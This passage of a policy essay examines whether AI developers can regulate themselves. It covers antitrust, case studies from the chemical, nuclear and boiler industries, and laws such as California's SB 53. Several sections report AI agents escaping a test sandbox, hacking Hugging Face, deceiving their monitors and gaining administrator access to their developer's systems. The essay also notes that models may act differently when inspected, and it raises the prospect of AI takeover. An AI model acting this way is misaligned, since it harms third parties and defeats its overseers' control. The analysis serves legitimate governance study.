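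A breach can hurt a developer's reputation only after it comes to light. OpenAI did not notice for several days that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so its customers could hardly have responded sooner. Customers also care most about faults that affect them, such as an agent that deletes their files. They have much less reason to pay for a lower risk of a disaster that would harm everybody, since they would be in nearly the same danger if they bought from another developer.

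Insurance could help more when a developer doubts the danger than when competition pushes it to skip the safety measure. At a fair price, cover for the developer's own loss of 100 would cost 1 a year if both developers took the measure and 3 if one skipped it. This premium only replaces a risk the developer already bears, so skipping is still profitable. Insurance would change the decision if the developer had underestimated the danger, because the premium would put a price on it. It could also do so if the policy had to cover harm to outsiders, but offsetting a gain of 4 would require a further 200 of cover, or $200 billion, which is far more than insurers normally provide to one company.

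### Antitrust law as an obstacle to agreements

Antitrust law may prevent developers from escaping a prisoner's dilemma by signing a contract. In the example, two developers that agreed to follow the guideline would each earn 7 instead of 5. But the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly could easily count as one.

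Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already sued on this basis. They filed their case against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September 2026, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

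The subscribers object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies replace individual responsibility with collective restraint. They don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their objection therefore wouldn't apply to Anthropic's six-week delay if Anthropic decided on it independently.

The subscribers will have trouble proving that there was an agreement, since rivals can publicly support the same idea and act alike without one. If they do prove it, safety may be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Developers that defended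 an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

Such a defence could fail even if customers gained from the agreement overall. If both developers in the example follow the guideline, the risk of disaster falls from 5% to 1%, which would save the rest of society 40 a year on average if a disaster cost it 1,000. Subscribers would share in that benefit as members of society, but they might still have to wait longer for a better chatbot.

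In September Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver before starting to talk. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* supports Altman's view, arguing that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems if properly designed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange information about vulnerabilities, and signatories of the White House accord have promised to meet to set standards.

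A narrow antitrust exemption would still give companies more certainty. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July to protect AI companies that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill.

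Companies have also sought a much broader antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance from regulators.

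Suspicion of agreements to slow down is reasonable, because such an agreement could protect the leading companies from a newcomer as well as the public from a disaster. A narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats carries little risk of keeping out newcomers, but it also does little about the incentive to skip an expensive measure. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to agreeing on a slower pace but only a small one to sharing safety information.

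Antitrust law is an even greater obstacle to enforcing such an agreement. In the model by Han and his colleagues, pledges work because someone penalises those who break them. If AI companies did this themselves, for instance by jointly refusing computing power to a developer that broke its pledge, they could face a second antitrust claim for organising a boycott. A public body could impose the same penalty without that risk.

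## What self-regulation achieved in other dangerous industries

Rival companies agreed to follow costly safety rules long before AI models existed. Some of these arrangements have run for decades, so researchers can compare the number of toxic releases, reactor shutdowns and explosions before and after the rules took effect. The results vary widely, even between two goals of the same programme.

### Responsible Care and pollution

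In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it at the end of the decade. The industry needed to repair its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash found that trade associations impose codes like this only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

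Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so by 2000, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

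In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether self-regulation works without sanctions. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

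Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, as were large and well-known ones. Neither of two analyses showed any benefit from membership. In the simpler one, members improved more slowly than non-members. In the stricter one, which in effect compared each company with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant, but few companies joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

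The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and progress sped up after Responsible Care began. The acceleration came from non-members, while members improved no faster than before, so the industry total alone would wrongly suggest that the programme had sped up its members' progress. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier.

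The trade association responded, in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had since replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside checks. These later changes do not refute the finding.

Other researchers objected to King and Lenox's method. A company chooses whether to join, and one that expects trouble cutting pollution may join to get help. Its slow progress would then be weak evidence of how well the programme works. King and Lenox also estimated changes in facilities' size partly from a figure that companies reported unreliably. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger write in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their study, that a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

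*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) measures the effect of membership by using reasons for joining that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the whole company can join more easily, but its plant in Louisiana doesn't become cleaner as a result. The Louisiana plant therefore gives a fairer test of what membership does. The study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

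The size of this increase is uncertain. The draft covered fewer plants and found a 7–9% increase in air pollution relative to plant size, but only in some versions of the analysis. The draft and the later paper both found, as King and Lenox did, that the programme did not reduce pollution.

### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same two economists then found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Membership reduced these by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. When they matched each member plant with a similar non-member, the reduction was only 0.66 a year for every 100 plants.

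The larger figure, 69%, needs caution because it depends on an estimate of how many accidents member plants would have had without the programme. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by the economists Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, gives that estimate as 4.31 a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the non-members' rate of 1.12. Members actually had 1.59, more than non-members. The result is also significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than most researchers use.

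The estimates also imply, oddly, that without the programme members would have had 6.70 accidents a year per 100 plants that involved chemical process failures or breaches of rules related to the codes. That is more than the 4.31 accidents of all kinds, even though that total should include them. The estimates are evidence that membership reduced accidents, but they are a poor guide to how much. The matched comparison would imply a fall of around 30%, which is more plausible and would still be well worth having.

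Responsible Care helped with accidents but not with pollution, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the difference lies in who benefits and what it costs. A company that prevents an explosion saves its own plant, pays less for insurance and faces fewer lawsuits. Its workers also want to prevent explosions, because they are the ones who would be hurt. Much of the improvement in safety comes from managers' attention, which Responsible Care secured by requiring safety audits and a report signed by the chief executive, who also had to face other chief executives at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually means buying new equipment, and for chemicals that no law restricted, the benefit went mostly to the plant's neighbours.

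AI safety measures divide in a similar way, because customers reward developers more for making agents reliable than for preventing a catastrophe. If the parallel holds, voluntary guidelines should improve everyday reliability more than they reduce catastrophic risk.

The American association began requiring outside certification in 2005. This is the obvious remedy for companies that grade themselves, but the results were disappointing. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. The first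 study could have missed a modest benefit because serious accidents are rare, but this is less of a concern for the second because emissions are measured every year.

One possible reason is that the law had caught up. In 1988, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements, but by 2002 only 25% did, according to Quality Digest, a trade magazine. An auditor who confirms that a company does what the law already requires will not change much. Another possible reason is that the audits confirm that companies have implemented the programme's requirements, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*, and a company can install a management system without cutting emissions. The White House accord's auditors could have the same problem if they check that a developer has controls but not how often those controls fail.

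Responsible Care seems to have helped its members in another way. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to other companies after a major crisis, and less once the programme existed. So the programme may have protected the industry's reputation without making its members cleaner. King and Lenox had worried about this, because a badge that every member can wear makes it harder for outsiders to tell a careful company from a careless one.

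### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry set up a much stricter system. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and by December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, each utility had largely gone its own way until the accident made executives understand that one more bad accident anywhere could ruin them all.

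The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the fullest account of how INPO works when it examined whether oil companies could copy it. As of 2010, INPO inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest were engineers borrowed from other companies for that visit. The inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and management, and it did not work from a checklist.

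INPO gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives of all the utilities and reads out every grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, though no plant has received that grade since the late 1980s. One chief executive said this gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

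A poor grade costs a utility money as well as embarrassing it. The utilities insure their plants through a mutual company they own, which charges less for plants with better grades. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its cover. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but that doing so would limit the member's ability to get insurance. Such a threat can work without being carried out, so the absence of expulsions does not mean the same thing here as it did in Responsible Care.

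The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backs up INPO's oversight with the power to close a plant. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the two worked together. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there, including operators asleep at work. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the utility still did not fix the problems. The NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987, more than two years after INPO's inspectors began reporting them. When the utility proposed a plan for restarting the plant, an INPO panel criticized the plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

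### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing?

Nuclear plants became much safer and more reliable. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, most plants had no automatic shutdowns, and radiation doses and workplace accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven. These are INPO's own figures, but the Deepwater Horizon commission reported a similar trend.

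Nobody can say how much of this INPO caused. All the utilities joined at once, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and it was that comparison that revealed Responsible Care's shortcomings. The NRC also tightened its rules after the same accident, and operators were gaining experience with a fairly young technology. A plant that goes from 63% to 91% sells about 44% more electricity, so its owners had a strong commercial reason to prevent breakdowns whether or not anyone graded them.

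Some evidence suggests that INPO added to the NRC's oversight. In 1991, GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found no sign that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, so plants were getting two sets of checks. Two years later, a watchdog group compared INPO's secret reports with the NRC's public ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, INPO had found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public.

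The watchdog group meant this as a criticism of the NRC, but it also applies to INPO's secrecy. INPO argues that plant staff speak more freely if its reports stay private. It tells the NRC about serious problems at a plant, but people living nearby don't learn the plant's grade. An industry-commissioned review in 1985 recommended naming the best plants and those that needed special attention, but the utilities refused. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

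The system also did not catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years. INPO called the incident a defining moment for the industry and made every plant review the case.

INPO's peer inspections probably made nuclear power safer than regulation alone would have, but there is no evidence about how INPO would have done without the NRC. Rees described the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox thought its presence might explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care had failed.

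### The boiler code

Steam boilers raised the same problem much earlier. In the early 1900s, boilers in American factories, mills and public buildings exploded several hundred times a year. Insurers had inspected boilers as a condition of cover since the 1860s, but many owners didn't buy insurance. In March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died.

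Massachusetts responded with a law in 1907 and detailed construction rules soon afterwards, and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers now faced the possibility that every state would set different rules, and that a boiler built legally in one state could be illegal in another. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee to write a uniform code. ASME published the first edition in 1914, with rules for materials, plate thickness, riveted joints and safety valves.

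The code became binding only where states and cities wrote it into law, and most American states now require it. In 1919 the chief inspectors of several states and cities formed a national board so that inspectors in one place could trust boilers approved in another. Manufacturers needed authorisation to put the code's stamp on their boilers, and an inspector had to examine the boilers during construction.

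Explosions became far rarer over the following decades, even as engineers built boilers for much higher pressures. The code very probably helped, since it prohibited known causes of failure, such as weak seams and undersized safety valves. But over the same years, steelmakers produced more reliable plate, welding replaced rivets, and automatic devices began to cut off the fuel when the water ran low. Factories also replaced steam engines with electric motors, so fewer of them had a large boiler. A count of explosions can't separate these causes. A better test would compare explosions per boiler between states that adopted the code early and states that adopted it late.

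The boiler code is an early case of co-regulation, though it is often cited as an example of industry regulating itself. Massachusetts law first created the demand for a uniform standard, engineers then wrote one, and governments enforced it.

The ASME boiler code also shows how a private standard can go wrong. In the 1970s, Hydrolevel was selling a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading competitor sat on the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code, and helped arrange an official letter that implied devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The competitor's salesmen then used the letter against Hydrolevel. In 1982, the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law. Developers who lend staff to write AI standards could be similarly tempted to use those standards against competitors.

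### Which of these conditions does frontier AI meet?

King has since argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation, judge compliance impartially and have a way to revise their rules. The three cases, compared in the table, broadly support his argument.

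| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Boiler code, where law adopted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who took part | Members of a trade association | Every American reactor operator | Everyone who made or ran a covered boiler |
| Who inspected | Each company inspected itself | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | State, city or insurance inspectors |
| Cost of failing | Polite pressure | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, possible closure by the NRC | The owner could not legally run the boiler |
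| Signs of trouble to learn from | Yearly emissions data and occasional serious accidents | Hundreds of automatic shutdowns a year at first | Hundreds of explosions a year at first |

Frontier AI has about five leading developers by one count, far fewer than the more than twenty utilities organised by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A smaller group can more easily agree on rules and notice who hasn't joined. But every utility joined INPO because it could hardly run a reactor otherwise. An AI developer can train a model without joining an industry body, and Chinese developers would remain outside an American one. New AI developers can also enter the field much faster than a utility can build a reactor.

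**Inspection.** INPO's engineers could examine one another's nuclear plants because their employers mostly didn't compete for the same customers. OpenAI is unlikely to let Google's engineers spend two weeks studying how it trains its models. The head of the American offshore drilling regulator foresaw the same problem for oil companies, which also guard their technology. Outside evaluators avoid this problem, and the six METR staff now working inside Anthropic are a start. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, slightly less than $1 million per reactor, and it matched the industry's salaries. Frontier developers could afford an equivalent organization many times over.

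The inspectors and any standards body for AI would also have to be independent of the industry's lobbying. INPO stays out of politics, but the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards for offshore drilling and lobbied against stricter rules. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards had sunk to a "lowest common denominator" that almost any operator could meet. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate among offshore workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both.

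Expulsion matters only if the member loses something valuable along with its membership. For a utility, that was insurance. A developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would lose some shared information about threats and suffer some bad publicity, but it could keep selling its models. If large customers or cloud providers required membership, expulsion would be a much stronger threat.

**Shared reputation.** After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry stopped expanding for three decades, so one company's accident hurt every utility. AI developers may be in a similar position, and some of their leaders plainly think so. But the Hugging Face attack did not stop the AI industry from expanding, and OpenAI launched a new flagship model two months later. An AI developer may also hope to win a decisive lead that would make the industry's reputation matter less, which no utility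 could.

Voluntary schemes have done badly where the threat of law was weak. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest American investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and called it "fundamentally flawed". After political opposition blocked regulation of toxic coal ash, the federal regulator stepped back and American power companies followed a voluntary plan for storing it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. Frontier AI developers face some state laws, but the threat of federal legislation is weak when the President opposes it.

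Other dangerous industries had frequent accidents and near misses to learn from. Managers of a plant with six emergency shutdowns a year could learn from one every two months, usually without anyone getting hurt. Aviation's lessons were harsher. American airlines had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s, and four or five by 1991, despite at least ten times as many flights. AI developers have near misses too, including the 44 incidents that METR documented, but the lessons may not last. What an engineer learned about a valve in 1982 was still true of that valve in 1992, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within months.

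### Where the comparison breaks down

By 1914, engineers knew why boilers burst. They could calculate the pressure at which a given plate would fail and set the limit well below it, so ASME's committee mainly had to get people to apply existing knowledge. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate when a model will become uncontrollable. A frontier model, unlike a boiler, may also behave differently when an inspector is watching.

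AI also differs from these industries in its worst outcome. A boiler explosion could destroy a factory, and the Bhopal disaster devastated a city, but people could still write better rules afterward. An AI takeover might leave no chance to do that, as Wildeford warned.

Even the successes were slow. American manufacturers had used steam boilers for about a century before they had a uniform code. INPO won its reputation for toughness at Peach Bottom, nine years after its founding, and Responsible Care took more than fifteen years to require outside certification. The White House accord's signatories are moving much faster, and their auditors are due within about three months of the signing. Whether those auditors will have anything like INPO's authority by the time they need it depends largely on the backing they get.

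## What regulation can add and what it can spoil

INPO's inspectors could be tough on reactor operators partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. Governments can give AI safety guidelines similar backing by making a developer follow its own published policy, approving a code of practice, asking for access to a model before release, supervising an AI industry body, or letting courts hold developers responsible for harm. All of these exist somewhere except the supervised industry body, which is still a proposal.

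The table covers measures that are in force or soon will be. The entry for SB 53 is based on the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The entry for New York's RAISE Act is based on a law firm's summary, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Measure | Who is covered | Main duty | Highest penalty | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
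| SB 53, California | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | The same thresholds | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
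| AI Act, European Union | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; safety duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents; the code of practice is one way to comply | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Executive order of June 2026, United States | Developers that volunteer | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | None in the order | June 2026 |
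| Liability, California | Anyone who breaks the state's general laws | Avoid unlawful or unreasonably harmful conduct | Damages, court orders and civil penalties | Long in force; a rule specific to AI since January 2026 |

### A duty to follow one's own policy

SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer still decides what to promise on each, and it can weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

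Some of the smaller duties address problems that voluntary disclosure did not solve. A company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It also breaks the law if it makes a misleading public statement about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

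The first public accusation of a violation came about six weeks after the law took effect. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that this model did not. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

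Whoever was right, other companies will have noticed that an ambiguous sentence gave OpenAI a defence. Under a law of this kind, only a precise promise is a legal risk, so a cautious lawyer will prefer "may consider" to "will". Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Legislators could raise that floor without choosing the tests themselves, by requiring each company to specify in its framework which tests it will run, when it will run them and what result would stop a release.

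The Hugging Face attack exposed a bigger gap in the law. OpenAI had no duty to report it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, because the statute defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

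A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this exclusion to cover OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own monitors. A prosecutor could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but would still have to prove the deception and the higher risk.

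In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not agents that broke into the developer's own systems. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session and did not say whether it would monitor its models even if the law did not require it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode welcomed the proposal but found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny", since the company had not backed the bill until the governor signed it.

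SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. It covers staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with power over the problem. It does not mention outside evaluators, so an employee dismissed for telling METR about a danger would probably have to rely on another law. The protection is strong for those it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

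New York and Illinois have built on California's law. New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version uses California's thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that it also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. In exchange for lower fines, New York gets a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can close gaps by writing further rules, without waiting for the legislature.

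Illinois adds a requirement that, from January 2028, large developers hire independent auditors each year and publish a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, neither of which the White House accord requires. In California, an early draft of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 so that enough auditors could be trained, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law does not require audits.

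### An approved code

The European Union's AI Act states its duties in general terms. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. A developer that follows the code can use this as evidence of compliance, while one that refuses has the same duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

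This partly solves the problem of developers that refuse to sign. Meta rejected the code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act still applies to both. The arrangement is also a cautious form of co-regulation, because independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Developers could influence the final text but did not write it.

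The code is stricter than SB 53 about incidents. It calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if the breach hurt no one. But the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so for the code's first year the legal duty behind it carried no penalty. The Commission has had this power for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how it will use it.

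The American companies would like to file the same paperwork with several governments. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant once they signed the European code or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have rewarded developers merely for signing. California chose a better rule for incident reports. Its emergency office may accept a federal standard that is at least as strict, but a developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then fails to meet it has broken state law.

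### Access before release

The June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for early access. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

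A forced withdrawal is a far heavier sanction than any of the state fines. If the withdrawn models had been earning $10 billion a year, a 19-day withdrawal would have cost about $520 million, or 520 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A withdrawal also takes effect at once, whereas a fine may follow years of litigation.

But a developer needs to know what it must do to avoid the sanction. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Without published criteria, companies cannot prepare for the review, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are responding to danger. Senator Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board, but opponents blocked his bill on 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord. Congress has therefore not decided who should review a model, what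 test they should apply, or what right of appeal a developer should have.

### A supervised industry body

A standards body modelled on FINRA, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026, would be a middle course. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

FINRA's power comes from federal law. Brokerages that deal with the public must generally be members, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. FINRA writes detailed rules, examines its members and fines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the rules, hears appeals and can discipline FINRA itself. A self-regulatory body for AI would have much less power if membership were voluntary.

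Google's own plan is milder than the FINRA comparison suggests. Developers would certify their own models before releasing a "significantly more capable" one, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, and Google presents this as an alternative to letting officials block a release at their discretion. A FINRA-style body could still be useful if it checked the certificates and if a false one carried a serious penalty. If it only filed them, developers would again be judging themselves.

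A standards body would revise a test faster than Congress, and it could pay technical staff more than a government agency can. The danger is that the developers funding it would also be bound by its rules. In the boiler code case, a company used its seat on a standards committee against a competitor. A test that happens to suit one developer's models would be much harder to spot than the letter about a fuel cut-off in that case, and a public supervisor would need its own technical staff to notice it. Small developers and outside researchers would also need seats, or at least a right to challenge the rules. No law has created the body yet, so it has no members, penalties or starting date.

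### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

Courts can act without a new statute, and a nonprofit has asked one to do so over the Hugging Face attack. On 29 September 2026, the New York group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law and wants a court order forbidding the company and its agents to enter computer systems without permission (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). It is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

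LASST was not the victim of the hack, and Hugging Face, which was, has not joined the case. LASST says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, but a judge may reject that argument. If the case goes ahead, a recent California law, AB 316, will stop OpenAI from arguing that its AI caused the harm by itself. OpenAI can still argue that it took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the attack.

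California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not have the same problem with standing. His office subpoenaed OpenAI the day LASST sued, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and filed its own suit in mid-November. The cover page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored its internal policies and tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

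He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that some agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's critical systems. He accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of the full set of incidents. The company responded to his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to the lawsuit, quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

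Public nuisance law is a promising tool because a judge can order a company to remove a danger as well as pay for it. A judge could, for example, order OpenAI to monitor every test in which a model has its protections switched off. That would make a voluntary practice binding on one company and give its rivals a strong reason to adopt it before someone sued them. Federal regulators may also act. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

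### How large must a penalty be?

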